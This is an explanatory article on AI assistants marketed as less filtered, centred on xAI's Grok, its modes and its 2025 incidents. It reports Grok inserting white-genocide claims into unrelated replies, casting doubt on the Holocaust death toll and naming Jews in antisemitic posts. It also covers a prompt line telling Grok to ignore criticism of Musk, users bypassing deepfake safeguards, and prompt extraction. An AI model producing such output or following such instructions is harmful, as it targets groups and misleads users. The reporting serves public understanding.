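# AI assistants sold as less filtered, and their episodes of hostile output

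## How an assistant's limits are set, and what "less filtered" means

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Amazon's Alexa+. All AI assistants refuse some requests, but a few companies sell permissive assistants, which they market as refusing or filtering less than competing products.

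The best known of these assistants is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023. People use it through an app, a website and X, the social network Musk also owns, where it posted praise of Hitler in July 2025. The company has changed its name twice since then. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and xAI became SpaceXAI that July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October Musk announced the present name, SpaceX Super Intelligence or SpaceXSI, which The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence* connected with President Trump's campaign against the word "artificial". The company was still called xAI during all the 2025 episodes.

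### Six layers

An assistant's limits come from six layers that shape each answer, listed below in the order they come into play. The speeds are rough, since companies differ in how much they test a change before it goes live.

| Layer | What it is | Who controls it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Documents from which the model learns to predict words | The developer, who picks and cleans the collection | Months: a change needs a new training run |
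| Post-training | Later training that shapes how the model answers and what it refuses | The developer | Days to weeks, plus testing |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation | The operator, meaning the company that runs the assistant | Minutes |
| Mode | A setting or character that changes the assistant's tone or limits | The company writes it; the user selects it | Seconds to select, minutes to rewrite |
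| Text pulled in | The conversation so far, with any search results or posts from X | Users and strangers write it; the company chooses the sources | With every message |
| Output filter | Separate software that checks text or images and can block them | The operator | Minutes to adjust, weeks to build |

Hateful material enters at the first stage, in the text a model is trained on. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimated how much of it is in Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. They drew 200,000 documents at random, used several language models to pick out extremist texts under three definitions of extremism, and checked the results with another model. With one erratic model excluded, between 217 and 274 documents passed the check, or roughly one in 800. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of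 these closely. Ten were extremist and six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative. Most of the rest were news reports, heated partisan writing or local quarrels that were hard to classify. The automatic check therefore lets through many false positives. The method also misses texts that no model flagged, and the two researchers treat their estimate of hundreds of thousands of extremist documents in the whole corpus as a lower bound.

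Dolma is a training corpus built for a family of open models called OLMo, and the study does not cover xAI. But most of the corpus comes from commonly used web collections, so Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on the same documents. If they are right, a permissive assistant needs no special training data to produce abuse. Nearly any model could produce it, and the layers added after this training determine whether it does.

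Most refusals come from post-training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, with examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the models do not fully match it: the rules are usually up to three months ahead of the models, training sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong thing, and no training can cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations. A written rule is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant will do at a given time.

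Changing the system prompt requires no training, so companies use it for quick fixes. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded one such fix in July 2025. Users had found that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and adopted their position. xAI added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reason independently of both.

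Mistakes take effect just as quickly. xAI traced Grok's July 2025 posts to a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and had to pause the replies the next evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. Outsiders can check this account only in part. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, xAI publishes prompts for the chat assistant and for the @grok account on X, but Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts appeared nowhere in the published history. Staff were copying the prompts across by hand, so the public copy could differ from the one in use.

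A mode is often little more than another system prompt that users select by pressing a named button. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had at one point exposed the prompts behind its characters, including a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist. The company had instructed the conspiracy theorist to try to win users over to such theories. A user who selects a character like that has accepted the general idea, but hardly the details of the prompt, which the company did not mean to show.

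The text an assistant retrieves is the only layer that strangers can write. In Willison's example, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web and found a viral joke about the July posts, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Grok's earlier output had become a source for its new answers. xAI could not delete the joke from the internet, so it added an instruction to the system prompt to distrust outside sources about Grok. Developers often repair a fault in one layer by changing another, which makes it hard to say afterwards which layer caused an answer. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, judged that training, instructions and the material Grok gathers had all probably contributed to the July posts.

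The output filter comes last. It checks the finished text or image, so it can catch mistakes that got past every earlier step. Filters tend to detect slurs well but insinuation badly, because insinuation depends on who is speaking to whom. Companies seldom publish how strict their filters are. OpenAI mentions, without much detail, that its product includes monitoring and policy enforcement outside the model. xAI used a blunter output control in July 2025, when it paused Grok's replies.

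### The content floor

Some of an assistant's limits change when a user asks, and some should not. The content floor is the minimum set of limits on output that an assistant keeps regardless of the user's request or the chosen mode. OpenAI has a few hard rules that apply to everyone, including businesses that build products on its models, and a larger set of defaults that instructions can override. A hard rule prohibits hateful content aimed at people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability, except in critical or educational discussion. Gratuitous abuse of an individual is prohibited only by default, so a user who explicitly asks for it can have it if the result breaks no other rule.

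Even a cautious company's minimum limits may leave room for some insults. How well those limits hold depends on how they are enforced. If a limit exists only as a line in the system prompt, one careless edit removes it. If the developer has also trained the model to refuse, and a filter checks the result, several things have to go wrong at once for the limit to fail. OpenAI uses the engineering term "defense in depth" for this arrangement.

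### Four things under one label

In an advertisement, "less filtered" can mean that an assistant swears, is willing to discuss disputed claims, writes sexual content between fictional adults, or is hostile to third parties. Third parties are people or groups outside the conversation whom the output is about or aimed at. Buyers who want one of these features may also get the others.

Swearing is the easiest to separate from the other things "less filtered" can mean. Amazon offers a mode for Alexa+ called Sassy, which it advertises as "unfiltered personality" with sarcasm and occasional censored profanity. The mode is unavailable when the children's setting is on, and otherwise requires an extra security check. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode* reports that it still excludes hate speech, explicit sexual content and targeted personal attacks. Those exclusions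 are Amazon's promise about its own product, but they are coherent, because an assistant can be rude without attacking anyone.

Limits are harder to set for disputed claims. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* committed the company's models to exploring any topic from any perspective, within limits that OpenAI sets. Problems arise when a disputed claim concerns a group of people. Czopek reports that xAI told Grok in early July 2025 not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and that the antisemitic posts came within days. The timing does not prove that the instruction caused the posts, but an instruction of that kind loosens how a model speaks without specifying a limit.

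OpenAI tries to set the limit according to what a response targets. Its model may argue that conversion therapy (attempts to change a person's sexual orientation) is harmful, because that criticises a practice. It may also explain how states have persecuted religious groups, but it may not list reasons for putting Christians in camps.

With sexual content, the dividing line is whether the people are real. In October 2025 OpenAI still barred explicit erotica except in artistic, scientific and similar contexts, but said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". It said it was looking for a way to offer one to adults while strictly prohibiting revenge porn and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). A sexual image made from a woman's photograph without her consent can harm her, whereas fictional characters cannot be harmed, so such an image belongs with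 hostility to third parties even when the request closely resembles one for fiction.

A company can therefore permit swearing, open argument and adult fiction and still forbid abuse of outsiders, so long as it writes and enforces that prohibition as a separate rule. The evidence for this comes mainly from written policies. Testing is needed to show whether a model that has learned to be crude in one respect stays civil in another, and OpenAI's own remark about lessons that generalise badly is a reason not to assume it does.

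### Who asked, and who can see

Abuse of a third party is requested hostility if the user asked for it and unrequested hostility otherwise. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user complains that a coworker types slowly. The assistant may sympathize, but even a sarcastic remark about the coworker is unrequested hostility and breaks the rule. In another example, a short, balding professor asks the assistant to mock him. The assistant should do so, and no third party is involved because the professor is part of the conversation.

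Blame depends partly on whether the user requested the hostility. Unrequested hostility points to a fault in the layers the company controls or in its handling of outside text. When a user requests hostility, the user shares responsibility with the company, which chooses what the assistant will supply. Some cases are hard to classify. Musk wrote on 9 July 2025 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would mean users requested the July posts, but Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting.

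It also matters whether Grok gives a private answer, which goes to one user in a chat, or a public reply, which it posts on X under its own account for everyone to see. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Grok through the app, the website and the @grok account, and warned that the link with X lets generated material spread widely. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described how, by the spring of 2025, X users had begun asking Grok to judge their arguments. In a thread like that, the person under discussion may well be present, and the model's input includes the angriest posts.

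### A joke about a colleague

An office worker might ask an assistant for a joke about a colleague, Martin, who arrives late to every meeting. This is the mildest kind of requested hostility. Training text will not stop the model from writing the joke, because any large collection contains thousands of jokes about lateness and many crueller ones about bodies and accents. Post-training could stop it if the developer had taught the model to decline jokes about named private individuals. OpenAI's published rules would probably allow the joke, because the user asked for it and lateness is not a protected trait. An employer that runs the assistant for its staff can also forbid jokes about colleagues in the system prompt, and the ban applies from the next conversation.

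If there is no such line and the worker has selected a sarcastic mode, the joke comes out sharper, perhaps with a remark about laziness that nobody wanted. If the worker makes the same request in a thread on X where other people have been mocking Martin's accent, the model also reads their posts. If its instructions are to match the tone of the thread, the joke is likely to mention the accent. The worker asked only about lateness, so the jibe about the accent is unrequested hostility, and it comes close to the traits that hate-speech rules protect.

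Only the output filter is left. It would catch a slur, but a sly line about pronunciation may contain no word that any filter would block. If the line gets through in a private chat, the worker can decide whether to show it to Martin, but if it goes out as a public reply, Martin and his manager can read it as soon as the worker does.

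## Grok's selling points and its modes, 2023 to 2026

Musk criticized ChatGPT before he had a product to compete with it. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", and that he would build a truth-seeking AI, which he then called TruthGPT. He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training an AI to be "woke" (a hostile word for progressive views on race, gender and similar subjects) meant training it to lie, and that the danger was deadly.

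The product xAI launched that November had a lighter tone. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described an assistant modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction, with "a rebellious streak" and a readiness to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Fortune (2023) read the latter as a mild criticism of competitors. On X, Musk called Grok "based", online slang for independent-minded, and said it loved sarcasm, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’ AI Chatbot Grok*.

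xAI gave little idea of where the limits would be. It never explained what "spicy" or "rebellious" meant, as Wired's *Elon Musk Announces Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ AI With Few Guardrails* (2023) pointed out. The company did write that it wanted to empower users "subject to the law", and that it would work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Musk added another limit after posting a screenshot in which Grok answered a question about making cocaine. The answer was a joke that ended with a warning, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot* reported, and Musk explained that Grok would tell people only what they could already find on the internet. That is a defensible rule for dangerous information, since a search engine would supply the same facts. It does nothing to limit abuse, which the internet also contains in quantity. Apart from whatever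 the law forbade, xAI had announced no content floor for hostility to third parties.

The company had commercial reasons to compete on personality. By its own figures, its first model, Grok-1, scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 62.9% on school mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% and 92%. Grok-1 narrowly beat OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, but someone who wanted the most capable assistant had no reason to choose it. Grok's distinctive features were its access to live posts on X and the promise that it would answer questions other assistants refused.

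xAI first offered the prototype to a limited number of people in the United States. They had to pay for Premium+, a $16-a-month subscription to X, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's xAI Reveals Grok, An AI Chatbot That Answers 'Spicy Questions'*. Other Premium+ subscribers got access in December 2023, and subscribers on cheaper tiers followed in March 2024. Only paying customers could use the less restricted assistant until free users got access in December 2024.

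### What the first versions did

The early Grok was less rebellious than advertised. Soon after the December 2023 release, users found that it gave progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender people. David Rozado, a research scientist, gave it the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores people from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Grok scored as left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk replied that xAI would take "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". In a post that TechCrunch (2025) later quoted, he blamed the training text, writing that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense".

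The questionnaire is a crude measure because it records which fixed answer a model picks, and the same model may write something quite different when a user asks it to argue a case. Musk's explanation is plausible, since rival models share much of their training text, but Grok may also have acquired some of ChatGPT's opinions in post-training. Musk admitted in 2026 that his company had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, which means training it on their output. It is unclear whether this already applied to the version Rozado tested.

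Musk had in effect promised that Grok would refuse less and that it would not be "woke". Rozado measured opinions, so his result counts against the second promise but has little bearing on the first. The evidence on refusals comes from TechCrunch, which wrote in January 2025, more than a year after the launch, that Grok still hedged on political subjects and would not cross certain boundaries.

Making an assistant rebellious requires changes to its training, its instructions or both. To reduce refusals, a developer can stop training the model to decline certain requests. To change its opinions, the developer has to push its answers in a particular direction and decide how far to go. xAI kept pushing Grok's answers well after 2023. In September 2025, The New York Times compared thousands of them and found that xAI's changes had moved them to the right on many issues, in several cases soon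 after Musk had objected to an answer.

Image generation became permissive much faster. In August 2024, Grok gained an image generator for paying subscribers, which used a model from another company, Black Forest Labs. It lacked most of the safeguards then standard in the industry, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*, and X filled with bizarre and offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world". xAI had not needed to retrain its chatbot to get this result, because a separate model made the images. The tool did refuse to draw a naked woman for a reporter from The Verge, and Aurora, the image model that xAI built itself and released that December, also refused nudes.

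### The modes

Modes gave xAI a simple way to deliver what it had advertised. The table gives the four main examples. Its last column gives the official access rules, but by January 2026 the age limits were easy to evade.

| Mode | Dates | What it permits | Whom the hostility falls on | Who can switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun mode | Late 2023 to December 2024 | Sarcasm and crude jokes | Mostly nobody in particular | For most of that time, paying X subscribers |
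| "Unhinged" voice | From February 2025 | Swearing, screaming and insults | The user, by design | Users who give an adult age |
| Companions, including Bad Rudi | From July 2025 | Insults and tales of mayhem from Bad Rudi; erotic role-play from others | The user and fictional people, by design | Adults by their own declaration; full access costs money |
| "Spicy" in Grok Imagine | From July 2025 | Nudity and sexual content in images and video | Fictional people by design, but also real people whose likeness a user supplies | A waiting list at first; later age limits and paywalls |

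Grok offered a fun mode as an alternative to its regular mode, which answered in earnest. Elizabeth Lopatto, who reviewed Grok for The Verge in December 2023, found it unfunny. Despite its aggressive tone, she noticed, it never mocked the person asking, whereas a funny person would have. A typical early joke, posted by an X employee, had no real victim. It was a vulgar reply about when to play Christmas music that told anyone who disagreed to mind their own business. xAI removed the mode in December 2024, although its FAQ still listed it as available the next month, according to Talk With Rattan's *Grok AI could soon get an inappropriate and offensive unhinged mode* (2025).

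In the same list, xAI announced a harsher "unhinged" mode that would be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like a beginner at stand-up comedy. The mode arrived with Grok 3's voice feature on 23 February 2025. By default it cursed, insulted and belittled the user without pause, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by the blog Joe.My.God.

Riley Goodside, an AI researcher, posted a recording of his own test the next day. He kept interrupting the voice and asking it to yell louder, until it screamed for about thirty seconds, insulted him and ended the call. TechRadar covered the exchange in *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point*. Another setting was an adults-only character that imitated a phone-sex operator. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* reported that users could also write their own characters. heise online's *Grok 3 offers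 voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories* attributed the feature's permissiveness to Musk's aim of having few or no guard rails.

Someone who selects the unhinged voice, like the balding professor in OpenAI's example, has asked for abuse and is the only person who receives it. The mode does not always stay within those bounds. Spilled's *stableronaldo demos Grok Unhinged mode causing AI to output racist slurs* described a live broadcast in which a streamer switched it on and got racist slurs and explicit sexual content. A caption on one screenshot claimed that he had written custom instructions telling the assistant to do so. Spilled is a weak source, and the caption may well be right, in which case he requested the hostility. Even so, if the report is accurate, Grok's voice mode did not reliably block slurs.

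xAI released the companions, animated characters with whom users hold continuing conversations, within a week of pausing Grok's replies over the antisemitic posts. Ani is a flirtatious anime character. Rudi is a friendly red panda whose alter ego, Bad Rudi, frequently insulted users and tried to recruit them into a gang devoted to spreading chaos. After users complained, xAI toned down Bad Rudi's responses but kept the character. Common Sense Media, which tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, found that Bad Rudi still discussed a range of objectionable behaviour. He is designed to insult the user and to describe violence as part of a story, but a story about attacking people can easily involve real groups.

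Good Rudi, the friendly version, was the only companion open to users who gave an age under 18, but in long conversations it began to answer in the adult companions' voices and produce sexual content. It also called ethnic groups "clans" and treated a racist joke as funny. The same model probably plays every character, in which case keeping the characters separate depends largely on instructions that can lose influence as a conversation gets longer.

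Age checks did little to keep teenagers out of the adult modes. Common Sense Media found that the website did not ask users' ages and that the app accepted whatever birth date they entered. When asked, Grok told a derogatory joke about obese people even to an account with a stated age of 14 and Kids Mode on.

xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool for making images and six-second videos, with a "Spicy" setting on 28 July 2025. The setting permitted nudity, which Grok's image generator had refused the year before. xAI said it had safeguards against fake nude pictures of real people, but users got round them immediately. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quoted Musk's March 2026 rule that Grok Imagine allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film. In American cinemas, under-17s need an adult with them to see an R-rated film.

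A film rating describes what appears on screen and doesn't need to cover consent, because the actors have agreed to appear. An image tool can put anyone's face on a body, and Musk's rule makes no exception for people who have not agreed. By then, xAI had restricted Grok's image tools after users made sexualised pictures of real people, as LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash over sexualized deepfakes* reported.

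But the permissive behaviour most likely to reach third parties doesn't require users to turn on a mode. Common Sense Media compared Grok's app with its account on X and found that the account had looser limits. It reinforced stereotypes more often, imitated accents and put humour ahead of safety. Unlike someone who turns on the unhinged voice, the subject of a public reply may not have chosen to interact with Grok.

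### The pitch in 2026

By June 2026 xAI had dropped the jokes from its main advertising. On its product page, *Grok*, it offered "the truth-seeking AI assistant" for writing, research and other everyday work, without the words "rebellious", "spicy" or "unhinged". In May the App Store description had recommended Grok to students, professionals and developers, and had also mentioned truth-seeking, the idea Musk started with in 2023. The change suits a company that wants office customers, but xAI was still selling the permissive modes.

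SpaceX described the modes more frankly to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026. It named "Spicy" and "Unhinged" and warned that they might be "harsher than our standard offerings". According to PC Gamer, the company thought they could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action, an advertiser backlash and limits on where it could sell its products. American law requires such warnings and lawyers draft them broadly, so the list is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it shows that the company treated the modes as a deliberate feature with known risks.

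xAI warned users in its *Terms of Service* that Grok might produce inappropriate material depending on the features, settings and prompts they chose. That is reasonable notice to someone who turns on a voice that insults them, but it doesn't protect third parties, who haven't accepted the terms or chosen the settings.

In 2026 Musk also restricted Grok on X to paying accounts again. Futurism's *Chopping Grok* suggested that he might be trying to save money or rein in the chatbot. A paywall could do some of both by letting fewer people ask for public replies, but it does not change what Grok will write for those who pay.

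## May 2025: "white genocide" replies and doubts about the Holocaust

In May 2025, Grok's public replies on X filled with political claims that users had not asked for. Users choose to turn on Grok's unhinged voice, but these claims appeared without any special mode. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, as it had for a smaller incident in February.

### The February instruction

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, X users asked it who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. They found that its system prompt included a line instructing it to ignore any source saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the company's explanation from Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully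 absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added the line without asking anyone, and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and when Nolan put the question to Grok, it replied that Musk did amplify disinformation.

Babuschkin thought the incident showed the system working as it should, because users had been able to read the prompt and catch the fault. xAI did not yet publish its prompts, but it let Grok recite them. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a post, no longer online, in which Babuschkin said this was deliberate because users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok. He had a point about detection, but a single employee had also been able to rewrite the assistant's instructions without anyone's approval.

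By April, after the line had been removed, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected that xAI was steering the answers another way, perhaps by further training, but couldn't confirm this. An ordinary model update might have had the same effect. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

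### 14 and 15 May

The May replies concerned the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a genocide. South African courts and officials have rejected the claim and attribute attacks on farms to general crime, which affects people of all races. Musk, who was born in South Africa, and President Trump have often repeated it. Trump's administration brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees on 12 May.

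The next day Musk shared a post about a South African road lined with white crosses, each supposedly standing for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*.

According to xAI, someone changed the @grok account's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. For several hours that day, the account replied about South Africa when users asked about baseball, taxes, animals, the new pope and the name of the streaming service HBO Max. One user asked whether a report of the pitcher Max Scherzer's pay was accurate. Grok did not mention baseball in its reply and called the claim of white genocide highly debated. It cited the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" (a Boer is a white farmer) and a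 campaign group's figures on farm murders, and added that a South African ruling had dismissed the claim as imagined.

Other replies answered the question first and then changed the subject. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) described one that gave a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers. The Present Age quoted a reply to a complaint in which Grok apologised for straying from Scherzer's earnings and then returned to South Africa. Cheddar reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same material when she posted a photograph from a dog show and asked Grok "is this true?"

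Nobody has a reliable count of the replies. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, reported dozens of posts, while VentureBeat reported that the topic came up in nearly every thread. X appears to have deleted many of the replies, so the record is largely screenshots and reporters' tests. The replies had apparently stopped by Thursday.

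On 15 May, a user asked how many Jews Hitler had killed. Grok replied that mainstream sources often cited around six million, but that it was sceptical without primary evidence because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. There is a great deal of primary evidence, including Nazi Germany's own records. In July, members of Congress raised the reply with xAI, and the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) pointed out that minimising the number of victims is Holocaust denial under the State Department's definition.

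It is less clear how long the doubts lasted. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial*, Calcalist and Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok caps off a tumultuous May* all quoted the same reply, so it may have been the only such answer or one of many. On Friday Grok told another user that the unauthorized change had caused the reply and that xAI had corrected the problem by 15 May. By 21 May, when The Decoder checked, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust and South Africa from mainstream academic sources.

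Most of the replies about South Africa hedged, and they abused nobody directly, but they treated a baseless accusation as one side of a debate. The Holocaust reply was closer to unrequested hostility, because Holocaust denial is an attack on Jews even in polite language.

### How well xAI's account holds up

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and posted a short statement late on 15 May. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and values. Whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

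There is good evidence that an inserted instruction caused the South African replies. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok made nearly identical points whatever users asked. Golbeck concluded that someone had set the response in advance and accidentally made it appear far too often. This mistake is easy to make in a system prompt, where an instruction meant for one subject can affect every conversation.

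Talking Points Memo's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* describes how researchers outside xAI got similar replies by placing an instruction to treat the "white genocide" claim as true in front of other questions. Their experiment shows that such an instruction is enough to produce the pattern, but it can't establish the actual wording, which xAI did not release.

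Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to print what it presented as the exact text of its instructions, which were to accept the claim and work it into answers on unrelated subjects. Such instructions would explain the replies, but Tufekci warned that a language model can invent instructions when someone asks for them. Grok also contradicted itself about its instructions. It told some users that xAI had instructed it to accept the claim, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* records a reply in which it denied having been programmed to do so. Nobody at xAI confirmed Tufekci's text, so it is weaker evidence than the wording that users found earlier, which Babuschkin confirmed in February.

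Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought the text was a reconstruction and proposed another mechanism, which Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* explains. Several of Grok's replies had mentioned a "Post Analysis". Fraser guessed that a second program, hidden from users, searches the web and X, writes this analysis and gives it to Grok along with the user's question. If someone had given the political instruction to that program, Grok's own system prompt would have looked normal. xAI's statement refers to the response bot's prompt, which appears to support the simpler explanation, but it has too little detail to rule out Fraser's.

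xAI named nobody, and outsiders could not check who made the change or why. In its statement, xAI promised to restrict employees, which implies that an employee was responsible, but it did not say so. The phrase "rogue employee" comes from a joking reply by Grok that VentureBeat quoted, and Calcalist later wrote that xAI had blamed a "disgruntled employee". Gizmodo suspected Musk, because Grok had contradicted a post he shared only a day earlier, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that staff might have acted to please him. The timing is suggestive, but no public evidence shows who ordered the change. If Musk did, xAI was wrong to call it "unauthorized".

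The unauthorized change is a weaker explanation for the Holocaust reply than for the South African answers. The Decoder suggested the reply might be a side effect of the change, but xAI never said whether the two were connected. Grok also wrote the reply on Thursday, after the South African answers had apparently stopped.

Another possible cause is the prompt that xAI had approved. The prompt xAI published for the @grok account told the model to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer to mainstream authority or the media, according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The Holocaust reply reads like a fairly literal application of that rule to a subject where the mainstream account is correct. The resemblance proves little on its own, and Grok's answers had returned to normal by 21 May. But if the approved prompt did contribute, restoring it would not have removed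 that cause.

In either case the fault lies with xAI, the operator. People who asked about a pitcher's salary or the number of Holocaust victims had not asked for hostility to anyone, and they were using Grok as xAI supplied it to everyone.

The South African replies also had little to do with Grok's permissiveness, since any developer can make its model fixate on a topic. Platformer recalled a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, amplified the part of its model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The altered model worked the bridge into a love story and into advice on how to spend ten dollars. Anthropic announced the change, but X users had to work out that someone had altered Grok. The Holocaust reply is closer to what xAI was selling, since distrust of mainstream opinion was part of the product's appeal.

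### What the published prompts cover

Publishing the prompts was a real concession, since The Verge found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to have done so. It also let outsiders follow some later changes. When xAI adjusted Grok 4 in mid-July, for instance, Willison could read the new sentence in the public repository that holds the prompts and their past versions.

However, the repository doesn't contain everything the @grok account receives. The files are templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. Software fills them in with the user's post and any search results before the model reads them. If Fraser was right about the Post Analysis, an instruction hidden there would affect Grok's answers without changing the published text.

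Even for the fixed part of the prompt, readers have to trust that the public copy matches the one in use, and in July it apparently did not. Willison recommended replacing the manual copying with an automatic update whenever a new prompt goes live. Without one, an unauthorized change like the one in May would probably not appear on GitHub, because someone who evades review is unlikely to post the result. Users would have to notice the strange answers first, as they did in February and May.

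The disclosure also left out some of Grok's features. SourcePulse lists prompts for the main assistant, search summaries and a feature that explains posts, but the instructions for Grok's characters became public because Grok's website exposed them. The prompts also don't describe post-training, which may have softened Grok's answers about Musk in April. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a comparison of AI developers, gave the company no points for disclosing what user data it trains on.

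xAI's other two remedies, compulsory review and constant monitoring, are internal procedures that outsiders can't inspect. Platformer welcomed the monitoring team but doubted that xAI would follow through. Review also has a limited purpose, since it stops changes that the company has not approved and does nothing about harmful ones that it has. The "politically incorrect" instruction of early July came from xAI itself, which put it in the published prompts. The Verge reported the wording on 7 July, the day before Grok praised Hitler.

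## July 2025: the antisemitic posts and the sixteen hours they ran

The instruction about "politically incorrect" claims followed weeks of Musk's complaints about Grok's answers. In June 2025 Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Several studies support that answer, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, as The Decoder reported. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), he also wanted Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors.

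On 21 June Musk asked X users to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" things, which xAI would use to train Grok. Czopek found that many of the replies were false, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether xAI trained Grok on any of these replies.

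On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. New lines appeared in Grok's public system prompt at 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. They instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) pointed out that these lines went further than the May prompt, which had warned Grok against deferring to the mainstream. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that an X user, Wyatt Walls, noticed xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. The Verge pointed out that xAI could have made other changes without publishing them.

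Antisemitic replies appeared the same Sunday. A viral post had complained that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and a user asked Grok what there was to know. Grok brought up anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity in Hollywood. A second user asked whether this was true, and Grok said it was. A third asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put these themes into films, and Grok named Jewish executives.

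The third question was leading, but Grok had already endorsed its premise, and Grok itself named the group. Because Grok attributed part of the claim to "critics", thezvi thought a very generous reader could still excuse the reply as reporting other people's opinions. WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) dates the reply to Sunday but doesn't give an hour, so it may have come before or after the new lines.

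### The sixteen hours

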